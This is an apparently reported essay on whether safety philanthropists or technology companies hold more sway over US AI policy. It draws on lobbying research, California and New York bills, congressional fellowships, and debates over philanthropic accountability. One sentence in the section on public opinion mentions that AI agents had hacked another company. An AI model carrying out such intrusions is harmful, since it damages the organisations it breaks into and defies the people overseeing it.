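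Each side has its own reasons to encourage scrutiny of the other. Sacks, who accused the safety donors of spreading propaganda, backs a group that planned to spend $100 million supporting the president's AI agenda. OpenAI sent subpoenas to organisations campaigning against its plans. On the other side, Coefficient Giving is the main donor to Transformer, which has published some of the most detailed reporting on industry's political groups. Guardrails Alliance, a safety super PAC, paid for a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to vote for a candidate. The Intercept reported both that poll and the Delaware payments. It has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024 and disclosed the lawsuit in its article.

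These interests affect who gets investigated. A small non-profit with no rich opponent may go unexamined for years, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Coefficient Giving each have well-funded critics willing to pay for research. The interests don't make the findings false, and anyone can check the Delaware payments against the FEC's records.

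## Does spending more buy more influence over AI policy?

Spending more on lobbying gives a side some advantage in American politics, but usually a small one. In a study of 98 policy issues, the richer side won about half the time. Technology companies spend 10 or 12 times as much as safety groups on AI lobbying, but this research gives no reason to think they have 10 or 12 times the influence. How a side spends its money may matter more than the total. An AI expert in a congressional office could plausibly achieve more than a lobbyist who costs the same, though there is little direct evidence on this.

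### How often the richer side wins

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 federal policy issues over four years. They chose the issues at random because researchers who start with famous fights tend to pick those where money was conspicuous. They found that 60% of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

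Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) gave the details in *Does Money Buy Power?*, an early version of one chapter. They carried out more than 300 interviews and collected records on more than 1,200 organisations. The correlation between an organisation's resources and its success was below 0.10 on every measure they tried, which means that resources accounted for at most about 1% of the variation in success. They then grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue and added up each side's resources. The richer side won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on which resource they counted.

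Those percentages are imprecise because they rest on at most 65 issues. The comparison leaves out issues with no active conflict, issues where every side got the same result, and issues with only government officials on one side. With 65 issues, the margin of error on a result near 50% is about 12 percentage points either way, so the study can rule out the richer side winning 80% of its fights, but not 60%.

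Part of the explanation is that lobbying is competitive. Groups commit money when they think they can win and when their opponents have already committed some, so heavy spending on one side tends to attract spending on the other. For example, safety donors gave to super PACs after seeing how much Leading the Future had raised.

Rich and poor groups also often end up on the same side. Leech and colleagues describe a campaign to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills. Telephone companies paid for it and recruited consumer groups. Nearly 100 groups backed the campaign, there was no organised opposition, and the House passed the bill with only two votes against. The Senate put the bill off until the session was nearly over, and a last attempt to attach it to a spending bill failed. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone.

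"It's not that money doesn't matter," Baumgartner told UNC Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, adding that the political system is biased towards the wealthy. Existing laws already reflect earlier policy fights, so a rich industry may get most of what it wants without winning any new ones. AI developers began with this kind of advantage. Few American laws dealt specifically with advanced models in 2022, so a company that wanted no new rules only had to block other people's bills.

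### Campaign money and other evidence

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies spend so little on politics when so much government money is at stake. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder took up his question in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2002). One earlier estimate implied that $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry had saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If companies could buy policy that cheaply, they would spend much more on it. Yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee, and only 4% of such committees' contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit.

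Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles on contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes against the donors' interests. They also analyzed how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce between 1978 and 1994, scored from 0 to 100. In the simplest version, another $60,000 from corporate committees moved a member's score by at most two points, while replacing the member with one from the other party moved it by more than 30. When they compared each member with the same member in other years, the effect of money disappeared. They concluded that most political giving is a form of participation, like giving to charity, and that donors don't expect a return.

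That conclusion fits the 21 million Americans who gave an average of about $115 in 2000 better than the four people who supplied 99% of the money for Leading the Future. Most of the evidence also concerns capped gifts to candidates. In the 2000 elections, political action committees spent only about $20 million on independent campaigns, compared with the $65 million that two AI networks spent in 2026. And votes come late in lawmaking, so a study of votes can't detect influence over which bills reach the floor.

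The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts Baumgartner's results with those of Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens and Page compared roughly 2,000 policy questions from opinion polls with what the government later did. The positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted the outcome much better than public opinion did. Gilens and Page are best known for claiming that average citizens had almost no independent influence once the views of the rich and of organised groups were taken into account.

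Critics have mostly disputed the claim about citizens. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical method would understate average citizens' influence even if it were substantial. In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. These objections largely don't affect the finding about interest groups, but Gilens and Page measured the groups' positions, not how much each had spent on an issue. Organised groups could easily have more influence than the general public even if the richer of two organised sides won only half the time.

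Other researchers have found clear returns to lobbying, particularly on narrow questions that few people follow. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) examined bills to suspend tariffs on specific imports between 1999 and 2006. Spending by supporters raised a suspension's chances, and spending by opponents lowered them. Opponents could also lower the chances without spending anything, by stating their objection. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz estimated in 2009 that companies lobbying for a temporary tax break on foreign profits had gained $220 for every dollar they spent, although the companies with the most to gain presumably lobbied hardest.

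Karam Kang's 2016 study of energy bills helps reconcile these results. Kang found that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a bill passed but still earned an average return of more than 130%, because the bills were worth so much to the companies. Nvidia similarly has an estimated $50 billion in Chinese sales at stake. Its $5 million of lobbying in 2025 would return that much in expected sales if it raised the chance of regaining the market by 0.01 percentage points. A company can therefore have good reason to lobby heavily even if it has little control over the result.

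### Lobbying as free staff

These studies mostly examine whether money changes what legislators decide. Hall and Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) instead tries to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if the aim were to win votes. It argues that lobbyists mainly give their allies free labour, such as research, draft amendments, speeches and information about how other members will vote.

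In Hall and Deardorff's model, a legislator divides a fixed amount of effort between one issue, such as AI, and everything else. Lobbyists increase the amount of work the office can do without changing how much the legislator cares about AI. Some of this help ends up benefiting other issues, because staff who receive a finished briefing on AI can spend the time they saved on something else. A lobbyist can limit this by helping the members who care most about the issue, or by offering help that the office can use only if its own staff also contribute. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying takes this second form, which they compare to a matching grant.

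The same reasoning suggests why a funded expert could make a large difference in an understaffed office. Suppose a House office has 16 staff who work a total of 640 hours a week and spend eight of those hours on AI. A fellow who can work only on AI adds 40 hours, so the office now spends at least five times as long on AI as before, even if the other staff drop the subject. An office that already spent 160 hours on AI, a quarter of its time, would gain much less. If it kept AI at a quarter of its new total of 680 hours, it would spend 170, and the fellow would mostly free the other staff for other work.

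Fellows also look cheap for the time they spend inside government offices. Open Philanthropy's 2022 fellows cost an average of about $191,000 each, or roughly $100 an hour if a placement lasts a year. Microsoft paid the lobbying firm West Front Strategies $60,000 for one quarter. To match the fellows' hourly cost, the firm's three lobbyists would have had to spend 600 hours in government offices on that contract alone, more than a third of their full working time. This comparison slightly overstates the fellows' advantage, because lobbyists also do useful work outside the offices they visit, and several of the 2022 fellows went to think tanks.

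Some of the model's other predictions fit what the safety donors' critics described. Hall and Deardorff expect legislators to welcome sympathetic public interest groups for their expertise, even when those groups have no votes or campaign money to offer. They also expect help to go to the allies who can get the most done, such as committee leaders. Horizon's placements with the Senate majority leader's three lieutenants on AI fit that prediction.

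But a fellow works for the legislator, who can ignore the advice or assign other work. A good lobbyist also knows which members might switch sides and when a committee chair is ready to negotiate, and a new engineer probably doesn't. Technology companies can support fellows too, as Microsoft and Google have done. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019) adds that policymakers can deliberately induce this kind of help. If an office hires fewer experts because it expects to get one free, the fellow adds less than the arithmetic suggests.

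A good test of AI fellows' influence would compare offices that asked for a fellow and got one with similar offices that asked and didn't. Simply comparing offices with and without fellows would be misleading, because members who ask for one already care about AI. If Hall and Deardorff are right, offices that got a fellow should introduce more AI bills and ask more questions about AI at hearings, but their members shouldn't switch sides. The increase should be largest in offices that had nobody working on AI before. If members do switch sides, the fellows are persuading them as well as helping them. If both groups do about the same amount of work on AI, the claim that fellows have special influence fails.

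Such a study would need to cover several years of placements, since the Washington Examiner counted only 15 Horizon fellows in congressional offices. Comparing influence per dollar would also need records of lobbyists' meetings with each office, which federal law doesn't require them to publish.

### What researchers have found about AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts about how industry influences American AI policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, mostly with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. Nobody the researchers contacted worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

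The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, companies tell officials that regulation would help China win a race, or offer their own safety policies as a model for the law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in ten and control of information in nine. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were currently important. One said the biggest channel was the impression that the whole industry agreed, because governments often defer to consensus. The commentator cainhillier argues that lobbyists can't dictate bills but can narrow the range of options legislators consider reasonable. Much of this influence depends on status and expertise, which a company may have without spending much on lobbying.

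Most of the experts interviewed didn't think industry had captured AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one thought the idea "just simply doesn't apply" when training a single model costs billions. They also named 14 goals that AI regulation should serve, which makes it hard to agree on what capture would look like.

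A former congressional staffer said that having more technical experts sometimes makes an office less likely to pursue the most extreme kinds of regulation. If that is right, a safety donor who pays for a technical fellow may get a milder bill than the donor wanted.

The interviews record what informed people believed before the fights over state laws and the super PACs of 2026. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, and this may have influenced the answers. They asked only about industry, so the results can't show whether philanthropists use the same channels. Wei was then a fellow at RAND, which Open Philanthropy has funded.

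*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms that can enable capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. A company can repeat an argument in dozens of articles without getting the policy it wants.

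*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. These findings give little support to one theory of capture, that companies overwhelm officials with technical material nobody else can match.

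Citing more evidence doesn't mean having more influence, and Tran and colleagues did not test which comments changed a rule. They mention a study of 854 federal rules, in which agencies that referred to comments left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

### Five fights over AI law

The table lists five contests over AI law from 2024 and 2025.

| Bill | Notable supporters | Notable opponents | Outcome |
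|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | CAIS Action Fund, Encode | Google, Meta, OpenAI | Legislature passed it, governor vetoed it |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Encode, Anthropic | Technology trade groups | Governor signed it |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Safety groups | Technology trade groups | Governor signed a weaker version |
| Moratorium on state AI laws (Congress, 2025) | OpenAI, Google | Anthropic, safety groups, state officials from both parties | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
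| GAIN AI Act (Congress, 2025) | Anthropic, Microsoft | Nvidia, the White House | Congress left it out of the defence bill |

Industry was almost certainly the richer side in the three state contests, but nobody can say exactly what each side spent on these bills. California's lobbying reports, for example, list the bills a company worked on but not how much it spent on each.

California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans for the most expensive AI models and let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm. Large companies spent money opposing it but failed to stop it in either chamber of the legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it. The companies' spending may have influenced him, but he had other reasons to veto the bill. Prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it, and Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones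 might be just as dangerous.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. Industry had no less money than before, and the same senator, Scott Wiener, had written both bills. The biggest change was in the bill's requirements. SB 53 made large developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it left out the liability provisions that had caused the most alarm. An expert group that Newsom set up after the veto had also recommended more transparency.

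New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Industry pressure may explain the change, but so may a wish to avoid two sets of rules. President Trump had also just threatened to challenge state AI laws in court.

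The moratorium is the clearest defeat for the richer side. The House had approved a ten-year ban, but the safety groups that opposed it had powerful allies, including Republican governors, dozens of state attorneys general, child safety campaigners and musicians who wanted to keep laws against AI imitations of their voices. Most members of this coalition had no connection to the safety donors. Leech and colleagues found similarly mixed coalitions in the 98 issues they studied. The final margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition, because a compromise had already collapsed and even the ban's main Senate champion, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

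Supporters of preemption soon tried again, though none of the following steps was an act of Congress. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating new language by November 2025. Trump's order in December created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. According to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), the White House proposed a national framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's.

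The proposal to preempt state AI laws became narrower in Congress as it gained support from both parties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which one safety group said did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill introduced in July that would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. It would stop states from adding requirements for developers in those areas and in incident reporting. By November, Trahan wanted to let states keep any law stricter than the federal one.

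Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The industry's tens of millions of dollars in election spending hadn't produced a preemption law by the end of November. The pressure did have some effect in Colorado, which replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. But Colorado's politicians had already been arguing about the law for two years, so they might have changed it anyway.

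Industry was on both sides of the dispute over chips. The GAIN AI Act's preference for American buyers suited companies that buy a lot of chips. Microsoft supported the bill, and Amazon reportedly did so in private. Together with Anthropic, they spent $30.4 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about six times as much as Nvidia, though most of that money went to other issues. Nvidia still won, with the White House on its side. Its chief executive's meetings with Trump may have helped.

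## Does the comparison rebut the capture charge or change the subject?

Industry's larger spending counts against the claim that safety donors dominate AI policy. It has no bearing on whether the donors' money serves frontier labs, and only limited bearing on whether they answer to nobody or crowd out other concerns. If critics have been harder on safety donors than on companies, that is a reason to examine companies more closely, but it doesn't show that the criticisms of donors are wrong.

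### The scale reply as an argument

Written out in full, the scale reply has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Industry spends much more than safety donors on influencing AI policy.
2. Industry's money opposes the policies that safety donors want.
3. When two sides compete over a policy, the side that spends much less can't steer it.
4. Safety donors can't have captured AI policy unless they steered it.
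5. Therefore, safety donors haven't captured AI policy.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. The claim that industry outspends the donors is true of registered lobbying, where it spent 10 or 12 times as much in 2025, but doubtful for policy spending as a whole. The claim that industry's money opposes the donors holds for Meta's super PACs but not for Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action. Even Leading the Future doesn't always oppose them. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

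In the study of 98 policy issues, the richer side won only about half the time, so the claim that the smaller spender can't steer policy is too strong. It is plausible that a side with much less money is unlikely to win most of its fights, but this suggests only that safety donors probably don't control AI policy as a whole. They could still have a great deal of influence in one office or on one committee.

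### A small budget in a small venue

Congressional fellowships in late 2023 show how this can happen. Politico's October article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that Horizon had placed six fellows with four senators and two committees. Five worked on AI, and the sixth, in Senator Todd Young's office, worked on biosecurity. Two months later, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described the other main programmes. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had just placed six AI fellows, and TechCongress, founded by a former congressional aide, had at least three.

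| Programme | AI fellows in Congress | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 5 | Mainly Open Philanthropy |
| AAAS | 6 | Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia (about 35%); foundations, non-profits and individuals (the rest) |
| TechCongress | 3 | Foundations such as Knight and Ford, with no corporate money |

Horizon therefore supplied five of the 14 fellows, or 36%. At the 2022 average of $191,000 each, five fellows would cost about $955,000, or 0.5% of the $191 million industry figure used in the 200-to-one ratio. If the companies had doubled their lobbying budgets, Horizon's share of the fellows would still have been 36%.

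The companies had a much smaller share of the fellowships than of the lobbying. Their 35% of the AAAS money would pay for about two of the six AAAS fellows, or 15% of all 14 fellows. Horizon had also given AAAS $150,000 to help start its programme, about four-fifths of the cost of another fellow.

The count covers only fellows whom reporters identified and leaves out permanent staff who worked on AI. It also leaves out two technology fellows whom the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation listed as "presented by" Google and Facebook, because Bordelon doesn't say they worked on AI. TechCongress alone expected to place 24 technologists in Congress that year, according to its *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023). At least one more of them worked on AI, in Representative Jamaal Bowman's office, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. If all 24 worked on AI, Horizon's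 share would fall to five out of 35, or 14%. That would still be nearly 30 times its share of the money, which is half of 1%.

A large share of the fellows needn't mean a large share of the influence. The Senate Commerce Committee told Politico that its Horizon fellow, whom it later hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law about semiconductors and research. Companies also reach congressional staff in other ways. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that an industry non-profit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and others. If the trip lasted three days, the aides spent a combined 36 working days with the companies, while one fellow spends more than 200 days a year in an office. But the aides included staff for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force, and a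 few hours with the right aide may be enough to influence policy.

### The reply against each version of the charge

The table sets out how the scale reply bears on each version of the charge and what evidence critics would need.

| Version of the charge | Does industry's larger spending count against it? | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety money has taken over AI policy | Yes, directly | Laws that moved to the donors' positions on many issues, and wouldn't have without their money |
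| Safety money serves frontier labs | No | Cases in which safety and a lab's profits conflicted, and the donors' grantees sided with the lab |
| A few rich donors answer to nobody | Only on how much it matters | Access that ordinary citizens lack, with no practical way for the public to check it |
| Catastrophic risk crowds out other AI problems | Partly | Less work on those problems in offices with funded fellows than in similar offices without them |

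The scale reply most directly addresses the takeover charge. Anyone who makes that charge has to explain how donors could control a field while much richer companies were trying to stop them, and why Congress never passed the licensing law that the donors' network supposedly wanted.

David Sacks's version, in which the donors turned the public against AI, also doesn't rule out other causes. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Hostility to AI seems to have grown after Trump officials began attacking effective altruism. By then AI agents had hacked another company, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had issued loud warnings, all of which could have alarmed people without any help from donors. Sacks would need to show that opinion moved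 more among people whom donor-funded campaigns reached than among others.

If safety money serves frontier labs, the labs' own spending makes the problem worse, because both push policy in the same direction. Pointing to how much the labs spend therefore strengthens the charge of capture. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, both urged Congress to require licences for advanced AI. RAND was an Open Philanthropy grantee. Matheny had also joined the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic, though RAND said he had no financial interest in the company.

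Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network promoted licences for Anthropic's benefit. California's SB 1047 also counts against this version of the charge, since the CAIS Action Fund supported the bill and OpenAI opposed it.

Industry's larger spending doesn't by itself answer the charge that catastrophic risk crowds out other problems. The relevant comparison is between safety donors and civil rights groups, and industry's lead over both doesn't help the civil rights groups. In September 2023 Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and others held a briefing in Congress on how existing AI systems threaten civil rights. Deborah Raji told Politico that Open Philanthropy's network far outgunned this loose alliance. Industry's spending matters here only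 because companies shape the agenda too. If Congress neglects biased algorithms, company lobbyists may deserve more of the blame than safety donors do.

Whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another depends on which resource is scarce. If an office spends eight hours a week on present-day AI problems and gains a fellow who spends 30 hours on catastrophic risk and ten on present-day problems, present-day problems get more time than before, even if the other staff stop working on them. Hearings are harder to add, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian worried that Congress would give AI only "one shot" before losing interest. Senator Mitt Romney said after one hearing that testimony from RAND's Jeff Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". His remark is good evidence that the testimony affected him, but not that he would otherwise have worked on bias.

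The comparison does little to answer the accountability charge. Scale matters somewhat, since a donor who spends $1 billion is more worrying than one who spends $1 million. But Meta's lobbying doesn't give voters any say over Coefficient Giving. Voters do have some control over a fellow, because they can vote out the senator who has the power to dismiss the fellow, but they can use that control only if they know about the arrangement.

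### When "what about industry?" is a fair question

The scrutiny reply can be a good argument up to a point:

1. Critics condemn safety donors for paying for policy staff and research.
2. Companies do the same thing, and the same critics object less.
3. No relevant difference between the two justifies this.
4. Therefore, the critics are applying a double standard.

It is a mistake to conclude from the comparison with industry that the donors have done nothing wrong. Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, gives the example of a boy whose father tells him to tidy his room before football practice. The boy refuses because his brother's room is just as bad and his brother was allowed out. He may be right that his father is unfair, but his room is still a mess. Dismissing the accountability charge because industry has a bigger budget is a related error. Bowell calls it the fallacy of relative privation,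 which means rejecting a complaint because a worse problem exists.

Unfairness is sometimes a good reason to refuse. In another of Bowell's examples, a manager asks one employee to work over the weekend but spares a colleague who has a hockey final. The employee can reasonably object, because the dispute is about how to share a burden. Scrutiny of AI money resembles both examples. Whether a funded fellow has a conflict of interest is like the state of the room, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone else's fellows. Deciding which group a reporter should investigate next is more like assigning weekend work, and the donors can fairly ask why reporters always choose them.

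Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when such replies fail. O'Connell (2020), in *Whataboutery*, argues that to the extent they are fallacies, they are red herrings, which change the subject. Casey and Aikin, in *What About Whataboutism?*, treat them as questions about whether someone has weighed all the evidence. In a later version of the paper, Aikin and Casey distinguish replies that point to a critic's inconsistency from replies that point to missing evidence. The scrutiny reply is the first kind and the scale reply is the second. This helps explain why "what about industry?" can fairly answer one charge but divert attention from another. Industry's budget is missing evidence if the question is who dominates AI policy, but not if the question is whether Open Philanthropy's grants help Anthropic.

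The complaint of inconsistency also has to be true of the critic in question, and it isn't true of POGO's Tim Stretton. He criticised Horizon's fellows and, two months later, the fellows funded partly by technology companies. He compared them to Banking Committee staff paid by Bank of America. Bordelon's December article was also critical. It described companies as "channeling money" through AAAS and reported that a former Microsoft executive, Craig Mundie, had proposed the programme and asked his friends at the companies for money. Still, the October headline said that a network "took over Washington", while the December headline said only that tech giants funded key staffers.

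The accusation is much stronger against the Trump administration. In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous", according to Forlini. Attacks on a movement's beliefs would be unfair even if every accusation about its money were right, but they don't make those accusations false.

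The fellowships may also differ in relevant ways. Companies were minority funders at AAAS, which had been placing scientists in government for 50 years, while Open Philanthropy had created Horizon. The October article also reported that a 2022 document had invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy’s interests in global catastrophic risks", while adding that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon says that it doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs. However, the AAAS donors, unlike Open Philanthropy, sold AI products. A single standard could therefore produce different verdicts on the two programmes, depending on whether it gives more weight to control over selection or to a financial stake.

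### The case for the donors

The best defence of safety donors is that they pay for something almost nobody else has a reason to buy. A lower risk of catastrophe would benefit everyone, including people who paid nothing towards it, so no company can make much money by selling it. Open Philanthropy gave this reason in October 2025, and added that competition leads AI developers to invest too little in safety. Cari Tuna similarly argued in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that companies have very strong commercial incentives to speed AI up, but that nobody has comparable incentives to make it safe.

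Stigler's theory of capture supports this defence, because a donor who pays to represent the public's side could correct some of the imbalance between a few companies and a scattered public. Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices need their own experts partly to avoid being "overpowered by corporate lobbying". When Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, was a congressional aide, nobody in Congress could answer his questions about a cybersecurity bill, so he asked a big technology company and felt "deeply uncomfortable" doing so.

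Election donors make the same case. Several told Curi that they gave mainly because they feared industry's money would silence candidates, not to support a party or a specific policy. They would consider it a success if politicians could speak freely about AI, even if those politicians disagreed with them.

Critics reply that two private interests don't add up to the public interest. Suppose voters want rules at strength 5, on a scale from 0 to 10, for both catastrophic risk and biased algorithms. Industry lobbying pulls both down to 2, and safety donors push the rules on catastrophic risk back up to 5. The rules on bias are still at 2. And because the donors are aiming for what they think is right rather than what voters want, they might push the rules on catastrophic risk to 8 if they had enough money.

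Defenders can fairly answer that 5 and 2 are closer to what voters want than 2 and 2. The objection has more force if work on one issue comes at the expense of the other, or if the donors' aims differ a lot from the public's. The poll on AI destroying humanity suggests that the public now shares the donors' basic worry, but not that it supports any particular rule the donors' grantees propose.

Defenders also argue that the donors have no profit motive. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from his investment in Anthropic would go back into philanthropy. If he keeps that promise, he has no personal reason to protect the company's profits. But his philanthropy would still have more to give if Anthropic's shares rose, and less if a law hurt the company.

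Other donors may soon depend on the labs far more than Moskovitz does. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes one such group. Stan reports an estimate of $370 billion for the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and its employees. If they gave away 10% a year and only 1% of that went to AI policy, AI policy would receive $370 million a year, at least twice what safety donors spent on it in 2025. Stan points out that a fall in AI shares would then cut the budget for outside scrutiny of the labs. Even sincere donors could find that the rules they wanted lowered the value of their shares and made their own work harder to fund.

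### The case against them

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, makes the fullest argument against this kind of power in *Just Giving* (2018). He describes big philanthropy as a way of turning private wealth into public influence, with large tax advantages and little accountability. In an interview with Carver (2020), in *State-Sponsored Empire Building*, he explained that a foundation has no shareholders or customers, that no other foundation can put it out of business, and that nobody elects the people who run it. He also said that those who deal with a foundation are mostly asking for money, so they have little reason to tell it that it is wrong.

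By this test Coefficient Giving is less accountable than Google, which is uncomfortable for defenders who think industry's influence is obviously worse. But companies' accountability doesn't do much for the public in this case. Google's customers judge its products, and few of them know what it wants Congress to do about state AI laws. Its shareholders may know, but they could well prefer a policy that is good for Google and bad for everyone else.

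Tuna treats the freedom that worries Reich as an advantage. She says governments must justify themselves to voters and businesses to shareholders, while philanthropists can support ideas they can't fully defend yet. This is a strong argument for funding uncertain medical research, where a mistake usually wastes the donor's own money, but a mistaken AI law would harm other people.

The money isn't entirely the donor's own either. Reich told Carver that donors in the top tax bracket received a subsidy of 37%. He repeated a story in which George Soros allegedly said that his foundation would do things his way because it was his money. In the story, a junior employee replied that roughly half of it would otherwise have gone to the Treasury, and soon lost the job. When a donor deducts a gift to a policy group, taxpayers help fund the group's efforts to persuade their representatives.

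Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* records Berger's reply to Reich at an event in July 2026. Berger sees large gifts as an extension of small ones, since in both cases people are trying to act on their own idea of a good world. He thinks requiring a public justification for this leaves too little room for individual freedom. He also argued that US elections ignore some people whose interests matter but who don't vote in them, such as children who need a malaria vaccine and people who would move to a city if it built more housing.

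Reich accepts that giving expresses a person's values, but asks why that should entitle anyone to tax subsidies and limited accountability. He doesn't want to abolish large foundations, but says they should "audition" for legitimacy. He thinks they can justify their power by paying for long experiments that governments and companies won't try, and then asking the public, usually through a legislature, to adopt the ones that work.

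Some safety grants fit this model well. A donor can pay researchers to develop tests for dangerous AI systems, publish the results and let Congress decide whether to require the tests. Berger told Smith that regulators might later hire the people who learn to do this work. Paying for congressional fellows fits less well, because Congress is supposed to judge the experiment. A fellow who helps a senator evaluate a policy that the fellow's funder favours has ties to both the policy's backer and its judge.

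Reich's standard is demanding, and some defenders of philanthropy reject it. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Plutocrats or Pluralists?* objects that his idea of equality includes equal opportunity for political influence as well as equal treatment under the law. But anyone who accepts Reich's standard must also condemn much of what Meta and Andreessen Horowitz do, so it can't be a double standard in favour of industry.

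### If both sides deserve more scrutiny

If both sides deserve more scrutiny, neither can use the other's conduct as a defence. Both charges could be true. Companies might steer Congress on state AI laws while safety donors steer a few offices on catastrophic risk, and a critic would need separate evidence for each charge.

Demanding one standard for both sides doesn't settle how strict it should be, since Congress could treat them equally by scrutinizing neither. Stretton proposed a strict rule that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests. Applied evenly, it would probably keep both Horizon's and AAAS's fellows from working on AI. It might also restrict fellows from TechCongress, which accepts no corporate money, if one of its foundation funders took a position on an AI bill. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office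 of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. Offices would lose less expertise under a disclosure rule, but disclosure helps only if somebody reads it.

Congress could also pay for its own experts. It once had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. The office's board was split evenly between the two parties. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that the office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. That is less than safety donors spent on AI policy in 2025, and only slightly more than the amount seven AI companies spent on lobbying.

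Such an office wouldn't stop anyone from lobbying, and it would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more. But congressional offices that could consult it would depend less on company briefings and on fellows paid by donors. The idea has support among people who disagree about the fellowships. Zwetsloot said he hoped programmes like Horizon's would become unnecessary, and an aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who had an AAAS fellow, told Bordelon that more money for permanent staff would reduce the need for them. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute said Congress already has the power to create such bodies and fund them as it likes. Few members are willing to argue for doing so, because voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff.
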